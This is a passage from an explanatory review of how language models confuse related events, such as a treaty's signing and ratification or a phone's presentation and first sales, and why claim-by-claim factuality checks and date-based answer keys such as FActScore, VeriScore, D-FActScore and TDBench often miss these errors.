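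| Model | No retrieval | With UltraRAG | With LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 89% | 85% |
| Qwen3-Max | 77% | 79% | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 69% | 65% |

Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2 got better at ordering events when given a moderate number of retrieved documents, then got worse as the number grew. Wen and colleagues suggest that irrelevant text distracted the models. They offer a similar explanation for the lower coreference scores across articles, where two reports may describe one event from different perspectives. They did not test either explanation in a separate experiment, and the second would explain false splits better than false merges.

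### From reading to answering

All of these tests give the model the events to compare, or at least a list of candidates. A chatbot that summarises several search results has to detect, without being told, when two of them are about different events.

*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) provides some evidence that this is harder. It tested 14 open models, with up to 35 billion parameters, on pairs of texts about the same event or topic. The models had to find every pair of statements that agreed, every pair that conflicted, and every statement that appeared in only one text. To find a conflict, a model has to recognise that both statements are about the same event, because different dates for two different votes do not contradict each other.

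The best model, Gemma 4 31B, had an F1 of 61 for agreement and 49 for conflict, but over 75 for statements that appeared in only one text. When Hossain and Karmaker supplied the sentence pairs, even small models were much better at judging whether each pair agreed or conflicted, so the main difficulty was finding the pairs.

This suggests that a coreference score could overestimate how well a model keeps events apart when it writes a summary. However, the models also lost points for leaving out statements or copying them too loosely, and neither error involves confusing events. Training on the task raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores for agreement and conflict by 19 to 28 points, so some of the difficulty may have come from unfamiliarity with the task.

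The inference is weaker still for a chatbot that answers from memory. If someone asks when the United States ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the model has no treaty record to read and has to recall that the country signed the protocol but never ratified it.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* distinguishes two ways recall can fail. In a "confabulation", the model answers wrongly no matter how the conditions at the time of answering are changed, probably because the information is missing or inaccessible. In a "semantic illusion", the model answers wrongly despite having the relevant information. Coreference tests are poor at detecting either failure because they supply the information and direct the model's attention to the two events.

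Theory suggests that memories of similar events could blend. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) analyses a mathematical model of memory in which a system settles into stable states that represent stored facts. Two stored facts can interfere and create an additional stable state that resembles a plausible combination of them but matches neither, which the paper compares to hallucination. A false memory that gives a ratification the date of the signing would fit this description. However, the analysis concerns a system with an explicit set of stored facts, and it is unknown whether language models confuse events in this way.

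A model can also do badly on these tests and still answer correctly from memory. Its training text may state many times that the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, while a coreference question may be about two minor accidents that don't appear in that text. Qwen3-8B's 73% on cross-article coreference therefore doesn't mean it would get about a quarter of questions about well-known treaties wrong.

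There seems to be no direct evidence on whether models that confuse related events when answering from memory also confuse them when reading articles. The closest is Suzgun and colleagues' finding that chatbots almost always answered news questions correctly once they had found the right article, which suggests that reading was not their main problem. But the study did not test the same chatbots on the same events without a search. A direct test would question a model about pairs of related events from memory, then give it articles about the same pairs and check whether it merges the same ones.

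## Checking an answer one claim at a time

Evaluators usually check a long answer by splitting it into atomic claims and looking up each one. This shows which parts are wrong and catches some conflation errors. It misses others because evaluators judge each claim separately, and two claims can each be true of a different event.

Suppose a firm presents a phone on 3 March and begins selling it on 20 June, when customers queue outside its shops. Newspapers call both events "the launch". A chatbot then describes an event that never took place: "The launch on 3 March drew queues outside shops."

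The standard check has five steps:

1. A language model splits the sentence into atomic claims, such as "The launch was on 3 March" and "The launch drew queues outside shops".
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by changing "the launch" to "the phone's launch". Researchers call this decontextualisation.
3. A search program looks for evidence on each claim.
4. Another model, the judge, decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
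5. The evaluator works out the share of claims that have support.

Both claims would probably pass, because one report supports the date and another supports the queues. The sentence would then score 100%.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Most versions of this check descend from a score that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, defined for biographies. If A is the list of claims in an answer y, and C is the source an evaluator trusts, then:

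FActScore(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ [C supports a], summed over every claim a in A

The bracket equals 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it does not. A model's score is its average over the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues had three systems write biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check the claims against Wikipedia. ChatGPT, in its version at the time, scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which searches the web, scored 71.5%.

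Sentences were split into individual claims because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. But a ChatGPT biography contained about 35 claims, so one false claim lowers the score by only about three points. An evaluator looking for conflations therefore has to look at the verdict on each claim.

The formula assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these sources and topics meet the assumptions fairly well. News about events often violates the third assumption, as when two reports use "the launch" for different days.

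Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores. That comparison uses average scores, which can match when wrongly accepted claims cancel out wrongly rejected ones. When ChatGPT was the judge, most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims.

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added the rewriting step and a check that discards irrelevant claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that this check also discards verifiable claims. It could discard a conflated claim in the same way before anyone looks it up.

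Song, Kim and Iyyer's own method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that a source could confirm, ignoring advice, opinions and fiction. Each claim describes "a single event or state" together with the details needed to identify it, such as time and place. This helps with the phone example, because "The launch on 3 March drew queues outside shops" would most naturally stay a single claim. A judge who found reports of both occasions could then see that the date and the queues belong to different ones.

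VeriScore also takes over a formula from SAFE that penalises very short answers. If an answer has n claims, S of them with support, and K is the usual number of claims for that kind of question, then:

precision P = S / n, recall R = min(S / K, 1), and F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

Evaluators still use these methods, now with newer models. *It's All Training* (2026) applies FActScore to answers about 500 Wikipedia subjects, using DeepSeek-V3 to split the answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore on GPT-5, and *Beyond Precision* (2026) combines VeriScore's claim extraction with FActScore's scoring. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is faster because it trains one small model to extract and judge all the claims together, but it keeps the "single event or state" definition. None of these changes adds a test of whether separate claims concern the same event.

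### Conflations within and between claims

The check works best when a single claim contains the whole error, as in "The United States ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 1998" or "The Vision Pro went on sale in June 2023". A judge with a good source can reject either one.

Min and colleagues found errors of this form in real answers. Perplexity wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker was the International League's Pitcher of the Year, while Wikipedia recorded only that he was its Pitcher of the Week. Perplexity may have confused the two awards, though the answer alone doesn't prove it. In a third of the 30 Perplexity errors they examined, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the answer on a name, number or date.

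Checking claims one at a time can miss a conflation when the error lies in how the claims fit together. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives an example from a biography of the actor Matthew Perry. The judge accepted the extracted claim "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor" because it was true of another sitcom. The biography was referring to "The Matt Payne Show", and the judge rejected the claim when it included that title.

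VeriScore can also miss such an error if the chatbot spreads it over two sentences, as in "The launch was on 3 March. It drew queues outside shops." VeriScore's extractor reads the neighbouring sentences, so it should replace "it" with the phone's launch, but it may leave out the date. The two claims would then be as easy to support separately as before.

Splitting an answer into claims can cause this problem even when nearly every claim matches the answer it came from. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misrepresented its answer, and 13 needed the surrounding text to make sense. But they checked each claim separately, so both claims about the phone would pass their test. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion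 in the literature that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth.

Even if a claim stays whole, a judge may have to combine several sources to refute it. *When Verification Fails* (2026) studies how such false claims escape rejection. It generates them from clinical trials, tables and charts by keeping every name and value from a true claim but changing how they relate, so that no single piece of evidence can refute the result. The sentence about the phone has the same structure, but it is not one of the paper's examples.

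### Evidence about the wrong event

The search step can also cause a conflation to be missed. Suppose a phone was presented in March and first sold in June, but the chatbot writes "The phone shipped in March". VeriScore uses the claim as the search query, and the word "March" will tend to bring up reports of the presentation, such as an article headlined "Firm launches phone". A report on the first sales in June would show that the claim is false, but it matches the query less well.

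VeriScore then shows the judge only the title, link and a short extract for up to ten results. A strict judge would find this evidence insufficient, because "launches" need not mean that anyone received a phone, but a judge that read the word broadly would accept the claim.

Judges accept many claims they should reject. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on FaStFact-Bench, a set of answers with human labels. The table shows the share of unsupported claims each method accepted, and its average number of searches per answer across this dataset and one other.

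| Method | Unsupported claims accepted | Searches per answer |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 47% | 36 |
| SAFE | 66% | 107 |
| VeriScore | 50% | 19 |
| VeriFastScore | 36% | 16 |
| EAVer, using Qwen3-8B | 36% | 3 |

These figures cover only claims whose wording closely matched a claim on the reference list, and they include every kind of unsupported claim. The figures might be worse for conflated claims alone, because a search can find relevant-looking evidence about the other event, whereas it usually finds nothing about a wholly invented one. Nobody seems to have measured this.

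EAVer needs so few searches because it groups claims that share a subject and looks them up together. For the phone, one search might return both the March and the June dates, which would help the judge. But EAVer still gives a separate verdict on each claim and does not check whether the claims in a group are consistent with each other.

A rejected claim is also hard to interpret. Song, Kim and Iyyer had people label 320 claims using search results. The annotators marked 55% as supported, 42% as inconclusive, and only nine claims, or about 3%, as contradicted. VeriScore therefore combines "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into one "unsupported" label. This is reasonable for an overall score, but a correctly rejected conflation then gets the same label as a true claim that the search failed to confirm.

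Longer evidence should reduce both problems. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes another method, FaStFact, which gives the judge larger parts of a document because short extracts often leave out the relevant information. The full article under the headline "Firm launches phone" would probably mention that sales begin in June.

### Merged people

The best evidence that an answer can conflate two subjects even when each of its claims is true concerns people who share a name. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) had a Llama 2 model write a biography of Dick Hanley. The biography combined the birth year of a swimmer with that name, 1936, and the death year of an American football figure with the same name, 1970. Wikipedia has a page for each man, so every claim was supported by one of the two pages and the FActScore was 100%.

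Their alternative, D-FActScore, first sorts the claims into groups. Two claims belong together if a reader with no other knowledge would think they were about the same person. The method then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the group's claims against that page alone:

D-FActScore(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σᵢ Σ [Cᵢ supports a], summed over every claim a in each group Aᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the page for group i. The only change from FActScore is that another person's page no longer counts as support for a claim.

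Chiang and Lee collected 500 ambiguous names, each shared by 4.6 people on average. For each name, they gave models five Wikipedia passages found by searching for it and asked for a biography. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models. The last column shows the size of the difference when an automatic version of the method scored the same biographies.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Difference | Difference, automatic version |
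|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 | 8.9 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |

Llama beat Tulu on FActScore but lost to it on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee say that open models score over 10% lower on D-FActScore than on FActScore, but in the human scores only Llama's drop was that large. The automatic version, run on all 500 names, found drops of 2 to 11 points for four open models, depending on the model and the prompt. All of these models date from 2023 and the names were chosen to be difficult, so the figures don't measure how often a current chatbot merges two people.

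The same idea can be applied to the phone example, although the method was not designed for events. A reader would assume that the date and the queues belong to one launch, so both claims go into one group. The checker finds no support for the queues if it links the group to the March presentation, and no support for the date if it links the group to the June sales. Either way, the score falls from 100% to 50%.

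Building such a checker for events would be harder than for people. Wikipedia usually gives each person a separate page, but a phone's presentation and first sales would share one article, and a checker that used the whole article would accept both claims again. Somebody would first have to divide the source by event. Chiang and Lee expect a similar difficulty even for people when the evidence comes from the open web. The checker would also need a rule for what counts as one event, and if the rule were too loose, it would accept an answer that merges two events.

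The program counted the people in each biography almost as well as the annotators did, but for Llama it found only about half the drop that they found. A program that groups claims correctly can therefore still underestimate the drop if its later steps are too lenient.

### True events in the wrong order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test containing false accounts made entirely of true events. In one example, a man is violent, he and his partner break up, and she later goes out with someone else. The false version puts her outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

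The test has 1,303 items, built from recaps of television episodes and summaries of books. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a fluent text with the events in the new order. Each item has four false versions. In the easiest, 80–90% of all pairs of events are reversed, and in the hardest only 5–15% are.

A checker reads the original script or book text and scores how well each version agrees with it. The results are AUCs, the chance that the checker scores a random correct text above a random false one, which would be 50% if it were guessing.

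| Checker | Easiest | Medium | Hard | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore, which checks sentences | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Qwen3-32B, reading the whole text | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

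FActScore did no better than guessing, as expected of a method that ignores order. It did slightly worse than ROUGE, a simple measure of shared words, which averaged about 54%. The same GPT-4o-mini scored almost 14 points higher when it read the whole text instead of separate claims, but 64% is still poor.

DoveScore is Zheng, Lapata and Pan's attempt to check claims and their order together. It divides the claims into events and descriptions, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", which have no place in a sequence. It checks each claim against the source, then takes the events that passed and sorts them twice, once by their order in the source and once by their order in the answer. The order score is:

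S_order = 1 − (pairs of events in reverse order / all pairs of events)

The final score combines this with the share of correct event claims, S_event, and the share of correct descriptions, S_desc:

DoveScore = α × S_event × S_order + (1 − α) × S_desc

where α is the fraction of the claims that are events. Take an answer with four events and two descriptions, all correct, in which two neighbouring events have changed places. One of the six pairs is reversed, so S_order is 0.83 and the DoveScore is 0.89. FActScore would be 1.

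DoveScore beats FActScore by almost 15 points but beats whole-text reading by only one, and it trails whole-text reading on the hardest items. The formula probably explains part of this. In the hardest false texts, at most 15% of the pairs are reversed, so S_order should stay at 0.85 or above. If the sorter makes a few mistakes on a correct text, or the fact checker wrongly rejects one or two of its claims, the correct text can easily score lower than the false one.

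GPT-4o-mini also performs every step of DoveScore, so the method has the same difficulty as that model in following events through sources that average about 4,200 words. Zheng, Lapata and Pan say the sorter most needs further work. They had it order the whole list at once because comparing events two at a time would have taken more computation.

There seem to be no published MontageLie results for newer models. GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, and later models probably do better when given the whole text, since the best ones usually put events in the right order on MiGUE-Bench. A better judge is less likely to fix FActScore's weakness, because every claim it checks is true.

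MontageLie tests only the order of events. The events in each false text remain separate, and none takes on another's date or participants. DoveScore would also help little with the phone example. The date comes before the queues both in the chatbot's sentence and in reality, so no pair is reversed and the order score would be perfect.

### Adding context or reading the whole answer

Putting more context into each claim is the easiest remedy to add to existing methods. Gunjal and Durrett (2024) argue in *Molecular Facts* that a claim should contain just enough context to identify its people and events uniquely. Their method first asks a model whether the subject's name is ambiguous, then rewrites the claim with a suitable detail, as in "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer".

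A test of this rewriting used 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's data, with the pages of everyone with the same name as evidence. The checker rejected only 22.4% of the unsupported claims when they were bare atomic claims and 38.8% when they included the extra detail, so it still accepted about three in five. The rewriting also increased the average length of a claim from about 8 words to 15.

Adding too much context to a claim causes the opposite error. A rewrite might turn "The album was released in 2018" into "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". If the source never called the album a compilation, a judge would then reject the claim even though the year is correct. In a separate experiment, Gunjal and Durrett estimated that 1.7% of rewrites made with SAFE's instructions added needless detail that could cause this error, compared with 9.6% of those made with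 a simpler prompt.

The experiments concern people's names, and an ambiguous event may be harder to detect than an ambiguous name. A rewriting model would have to detect that the phone had two launches and take the added detail from the answer, not from its training data. If it used its training data to change "The launch drew queues" to "The June launch drew queues", it would correct the chatbot's mistake before the judge checked the claim.

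Wanner and colleagues' DnDScore method gives the judge both the short claim and the longer version, and has it check only whether the short one is true. On biographies by 12 models, this changed 16.5% of verdicts from false to true and 0.5% from true to false. The context mostly corrected verdicts on true claims that were unclear without it. Some of these corrections are useful, as when the longer version replaced "She" with "Susan Sarandon", but they don't help catch conflations.

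The design could even let a conflation go undetected. In one case the context gave a Mexican wrestler another wrestler's real name, and DnDScore still accepted the short claim that he had begun his career. Wanner and colleagues count this as a success because the short claim was true. In the same way, a judge could accept the claim that the phone's launch drew queues and ignore the false date in the context.

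*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) instead checks the context as part of the claim. It stores each claim as a short core with separate details attached, such as "launch, drew, queues" with the time "3 March". The judge sees the core and details together and marks which part is wrong, so the sentence about the phone could score one out of two. This seems the best of these formats for detecting conflation, because it keeps the date attached to the event and shows where the mismatch is.

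TriQua's results do not cover that use. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.89 to 0.91 for ChatGPT's biographies, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for VeriScore. The human scores came from Min and colleagues' claim-by-claim labels, so a close match to them is little evidence that TriQua can detect a merger. TriQua would also miss the error if the extractor did not attach the date to the queues.

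Judging the whole answer avoids the problem of deciding which context to keep. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) gives a judge the facts from a news article and a selection of them, and asks whether the selection would seriously mislead a reader about the event. An evaluator could ask the same question about a chatbot's claims. But the verdict would cover more than conflation, since a selection can also mislead by leaving out a caveat. A single verdict on a long answer is also less useful for locating errors, and locating them was the original reason for splitting answers into claims.

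A combination might keep most of the benefits. After the usual check, a judge could check whether the evidence for claims that a reader would connect all concerns one event. For the phone, the judge would see a report from March beside one from June. This would need no new searches and would still show which claims clash, but it would work only if the first search had found evidence about the right events. Nobody seems to have tested it on conflations, and *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) concludes that no factuality metric has proved robust across tasks, least of all for subtle errors.

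## Grading answers about dates and stages

Questions with short answers are easier to grade than biographies or news summaries because the evaluator can write down the correct answer, called the key, in advance. A grader, usually another language model, compares the chatbot's response with the key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grader accepts different wording if the meaning is the same, so "4 Nov 2016" matches the key "November 4, 2016".

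If a chatbot is asked for the date of one stage and gives the date of another, the grader can notice only if the two dates differ at the level of detail in the answer key. If the key gives only the year, the grader will often miss the error.

### How exact the key has to be

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change on 12 December 2015, and it opened for signature on 22 April 2016. Enough countries had joined by 5 October 2016 for it to enter into force 30 days later, on 4 November. The table shows how a grader would mark five responses to the question "When did the Paris Agreement enter into force?"

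| Response | What happened then | Key: "2016" | Key: "November 2016" |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Adoption | Wrong | Wrong |
| April 2016 | Opening for signature | Correct | Wrong |
| October 2016 | Enough countries had joined | Correct | Wrong |
| November 2016 | Entry into force | Correct | Correct |
| 2016 | Three of the four events | Correct | Depends on the grader |

The year-level key catches answers that confuse the entry into force with the adoption, but not with the opening for signature, because only the adoption happened in a different year. The length of time between the events has little to do with it. The adoption came only four months before the opening for signature, but in the previous calendar year. The entry into force came more than six months after the opening for signature, but both were in 2016.

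An answer key needs only the year to distinguish the stages of the Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted in 1997, opened for signature in 1998 and brought into force in 2005. When two events fall in the same month, the key needs the day to show whether a model has confused them. Emmanuel Macron, for example, won the French presidential election on 7 May 2017 and took office on 14 May.

An exact answer key helps little when the response is vague. Rejecting a bare "2016" penalises a model that would have given the right month if asked, while accepting it also credits a model that would have wrongly said April. The simplest solution is to ask for the month in the question.

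Another option, converting vague dates to exact ones by a fixed rule, would not work for grading. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) uses such a rule to check whether a forecasting model relies on information from after a cutoff date. The rule treats "2023" as 31 December 2023 so that the check doesn't miss a fact from late in the year. That is sensible for their purpose, but in grading, the same rule would turn "2016" into 31 December 2016, which matches no stage of the Paris Agreement.

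Exact answer keys also produce more errors unrelated to conflation. With a day-level key, "5 November 2016" and "22 April 2016" are both wrong, although the first is off by one day and the second is the date of a different stage. To tell these errors apart, the evaluator also has to store the dates of the other stages.

### Questions with more than one right answer

A strict answer key can also reject a correct answer. "When did the Paris Agreement start?" could refer to its adoption in 2015, its entry into force in 2016, or the start of most countries' first climate pledges in 2020 or 2021. If the key is "November 2016", the grader will reject "It started in December 2015, when governments adopted it". Counting this as stage confusion would overstate how often the model conflates events.

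Naming the stage in the question avoids the problem. If the question has to leave the stage open, the answer key can list several dates, but then the grader must check that the answer matches each date to the right stage. Otherwise the grader would accept "The agreement entered into force in December 2015" because December 2015 is on the list.

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, deals with ambiguity mainly through its rules for writing questions. Writers had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when", and each question had to have a single, indisputable answer. A second person then answered each question independently, and the team dropped any question the two disagreed on.

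These rules settle how exact an answer should be, but a question that asks for a year cannot reveal whether a model confused two events in that year. Dropping disputed questions probably also removes some of the events that models are most likely to conflate, because people are more likely to disagree about the date of something that happened in stages.

SimpleQA Verified, which Lukas Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in 2025, is a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 of these questions. Among other changes, it gives numerical answers a range that the grader should accept. This makes sense for populations and distances, which sources often round, but would be risky for dates. Apple opened pre-orders for the Vision Pro on 19 January 2024 and began selling it on 2 February, so a grader that allowed a month's difference would accept one date for the other. Neither benchmark seems to have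 published figures on how many wrong dates belong to a related event.

### Right answers with wrong dates

A model can also answer a question correctly but be wrong about when something happened. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly named the king of Sweden but got the start of his reign wrong. An ordinary grader would check only the name, whereas the paper's benchmark, TDBench, scores the dates separately.

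TDBench generates its questions from databases in which every row has a start and an end date, such as a list of national leaders and their terms:

1. The program uses a rule about the data to decide what to ask. For example, a country and a role, such as president, identify only one person at any given time, so a question can supply the country and role and ask for the name.
2. It adds a condition about time, such as a term ending before a given date.
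3. It writes the question as a database query, and GPT-4o translates the query into English.
4. It runs the query to get the key.

One question asks which president of Brazil left office exactly four months before 1 May 2019. The program stores the correct answer, Michel Temer, along with the date needed to work it out, 1 January 2019. The model is prompted to state the dates it relied on, and another model judges whether they are right. Some questions need only a start or end date, while others need both. A manual check found that GPT-4o had translated 91.5% of the queries correctly and that the judge was right about the dates 91.1% of the time.

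Kim and colleagues tested eight models from 2022 to 2024 on questions about current facts, without giving them the database. The table shows results on the Wikipedia data for three of the models and the average for all eight. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and dates | Share of correct answers without correct dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.9% | 48.8% | 34% |
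| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.6% | 56.7% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.3% | 32.8% | 53% |
| Average of eight models | 56.9% | 35.2% | 38% |

GPT-4o gave the most correct answers, but Llama did best when the dates had to be right too. The paper reports an average gap of 21.7% of all responses between these two scores, which is 38% of the correct answers. If the judge was as accurate here as in the manual check, its mistakes would account for only about nine of the 21.7 percentage points, even if every mistake had marked a right date as wrong.

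The gap was even larger on questions from a database of same-sex marriage laws. The models answered 83.5% of them correctly on average, but gave both the right answer and the right dates for only 40.7%. Some of the wrong dates may be when a parliament passed a law rather than when it took effect, but the scores do not show how many.

The time score also treats all wrong dates alike. A model that dates the start of Donald Trump's second term to November 2024, when he won the election, gets the same score as one that dates it to March 2023. TDBench could distinguish the two errors if the database also contained election dates.

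TDBench also includes questions that have no answer. These are useful because some conflations involve an event that never happened, such as the United States ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. In one question, the model must name the American president whose term ended exactly half a year before 20 January 2001. No president's term ended then, but one model answered Bill Clinton, whose term ended on 20 January 2001. Kim and colleagues suspect that the model just matched the date in the question.

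When the prompt included relevant database rows, the eight models averaged 58% on questions with one answer but only 34% on questions with no answer. These questions mostly test whether a model can apply a time condition, so the low score is only indirect evidence that models would invent a ratification date. But it does show that evaluators should not assume models will point out when a question has no answer.

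### Storing announcements and events separately

Three recent projects distinguish an event from its announcement, or a plan from its fulfilment, but none was built to test whether chatbots conflate them.

*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents TimesX, a benchmark for forecasting figures such as commodity prices with the help of news. Each news item has an announcement date, an occurrence date and a type such as "scheduled" or "retrospective". A forecaster may use an announcement as soon as it is public, even if the event is still weeks away, so TimesX includes only items announced before the forecast period begins.

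A key with these two fields would separate the Vision Pro's announcement from the start of its sales. But two fields may be too few, because Apple made two announcements. It presented the headset in June 2023, then announced on 8 January 2024 that it would go on sale on 2 February. The instructions define the announcement date as the day the news of an event was published or first announced, which could mean either June 2023 or 8 January 2024.

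Another set of instructions in TimesX tells a model to check each statement against a web page and label it "Confirmed", "Anticipated", "Speculation" or "Not_Found". In a worked example based on Apple's January press release, the statement that the Vision Pro "will be available on February 2, 2024" is labeled "Confirmed", although the headset was not yet on sale. The label is reasonable if it means that Apple confirmed the plan, but anyone who reuses the data to check facts could easily take it to mean that sales had begun.

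Liu and colleagues checked their program's dates for 50 random events against a person's annotations, and 47 matched exactly. Two were one or two days late, and one was a day early because the event had several stages and it was unclear which one to date. This is encouraging, but with only 50 events the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. The audit also gives a single figure for dates, so it does not show whether the program ever swapped an announcement date with an occurrence date.

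Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, train models to answer as if it were an earlier date. A model answering as of May 2015, for example, should not mention that Elon Musk later bought Twitter. They had GPT-5.4 write critiques of sample answers and trained smaller models on the critiques. For encyclopedia-style answers, GPT-5.4 had to follow the rule that an answer may say an event was scheduled or announced if people knew this at the time, but may not present the event as having already happened. This rule comes close to defining one kind of stage confusion.

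Under this rule, with a cutoff of 15 January 2024, "Apple plans to release the Vision Pro in February" is acceptable and "Apple released the Vision Pro in February" is not, although the second sentence is true today. The rule is less useful for ordinary fact-checking, where both events are usually in the past. For example, it does not apply if a chatbot claims today that the headset went on sale in June 2023, because the release is no longer in the future.

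In a model with 7 billion parameters, the training reduced the share of claims that relied on later information from 22% to 14%. The share stayed at 22% when Ding and colleagues used critiques that checked facts but not their timing, which suggests that the attention to timing helped. But the figures cover every kind of later information, so they do not show how often the trained model still presented a plan as a fact. They also do not show how reliably GPT-5.4 applied the rule.

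The third project, by Zhang and Stadie (2026) in *TEMPO*, also concerns forecasts about the past. If a model "predicts" the outcome of a 2018 court case, it may be repeating a verdict from its training data. One of the methods they test therefore splits the model's explanation into claims and sorts them into seven types, including "discrete event" and "publication/announcement". On paper, these two types separate an event from its announcement, as a conflation test needs to do.

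The sorting does little to keep the two apart, because the program sends both types through the same search, which looks for the date the information first became public. Labelling a product launch as an announcement would therefore make no difference. Zhang and Stadie do not report how accurate the sorting is.

A separate program checks whether the date a model gives for a fact is plausible. In a test on questions about events too recent for the models to know, it flagged at most 0.7% of claims as later information. This shows that the program rarely raises false alarms, but the test doesn't measure how many real cases it misses.

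This date checker is instructed to date some events by their announcement. For an acquisition, it uses the date of the press release or regulatory filing. It would therefore probably date Hewlett-Packard's purchase of EDS to May 2008, when the companies announced the deal, although they completed it in August. That suits a forecasting test, because investors knew about the purchase in May. In a test of truthfulness, the same rule would make the answer key conflate the announcement with the completed purchase.

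The date checker can still catch a conflation by accident. In one test, a model had to estimate the basketball player Patty Mills's next salary using only information from before 2 August 2021. It wrote that Mills had been a key player for the Brooklyn Nets in the 2020–21 season, but he had spent that season with the San Antonio Spurs and signed with the Nets on 10 August. The model had probably confused one season with the next. The checker flagged the claim because it gave the claim the date of the signing, which came after the cutoff. If the cutoff had been in September, the checker would have passed the same false claim.

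## Designing a test that isolates conflation

A test that isolates conflation has to ask about events that are easy to confuse and count those confusions separately from other mistakes. Several tests use confusable events, but none seems to count the confusions separately. The closest is *SemEval-2018 Task 5* (Postma, Ilievski and Vossen, 2018), a competition in which software had to count similar events in local news.

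### Counting events in the news

A typical question was how many killings happened in Columbus, Mississippi, in 2016. The software received news articles about killings that matched the question and about incidents that nearly matched, such as a killing in the same city a year later and an injury in Columbus, Georgia.

Postma and colleagues built the questions from databases, mainly the Gun Violence Archive, which records the place, date and participants of American shootings and links to news reports. For each question, a program combined a type of event (killing, injury, fire or job dismissal) with two details, such as a town and a month. It then listed the incidents that met every condition and the near matches that met only some. The researchers kept questions with many near matches and favoured ambiguous names such as Wilmington, a city in at least three of the states in their data.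 The final test had 4,485 questions.

The Gun Violence Corpus, on which GPT-3.5 later made many false merges, came from the same archive. Vossen, Ilievski and colleagues explain the method in *Don't Annotate, but Validate*. The archive already showed which incident each article was about, so annotators only had to mark the words that referred to the incident and choose the type of event and the victims. A program then worked out which mentions corefer. Annotators usually have to compare event mentions with one another, which takes longer and longer as articles are added. Two students annotated 510 articles on 241 incidents in six weeks, with a kappa of 0.72 on a sample of 25 articles.

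This method suits a conflation test mainly because existing records establish which events are distinct before anyone reads an article. Such records are plentiful. Vossen and colleagues found over 70,000 elections, accidents and other events with a date and place in Wikidata, a free public database. Pairs drawn from such a list would mostly test instance confusion. Testing stage confusion requires records that date each stage, such as the United Nations' treaty record.

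Software that merges two killings counts them as one, so its answer is too low. But the count can be wrong for other reasons, or right despite a merge. Suppose three killings fit the question:

| What the software does | Its count |
|---|---|
| Finds all three and keeps them apart | 3 |
| Merges two of them | 2 |
| Misses the only article about one of them | 2 |
| Counts one killing twice because two articles report it | 4 |
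| Merges two and wrongly adds a killing from 2017 | 3 |

Postma and colleagues also scored whether each system found the right articles and how well it grouped event mentions. These scores could help separate the causes of a wrong count. If a system finds exactly the right articles but its count is too low, it has probably merged some incidents. But the published results are averages for each score, so they don't show how often this happened.

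The best team counted events correctly in 26% of cases and victims in 30%. A baseline that treated every matching article as a separate incident got 18% of the event counts right and beat every team on fires. The team with the best event counts had an F1 of only 31 out of 100 for finding the right articles, so some of its correct counts were probably based on the wrong ones. Another team had an F1 of 51 but counted correctly in 17% of cases.

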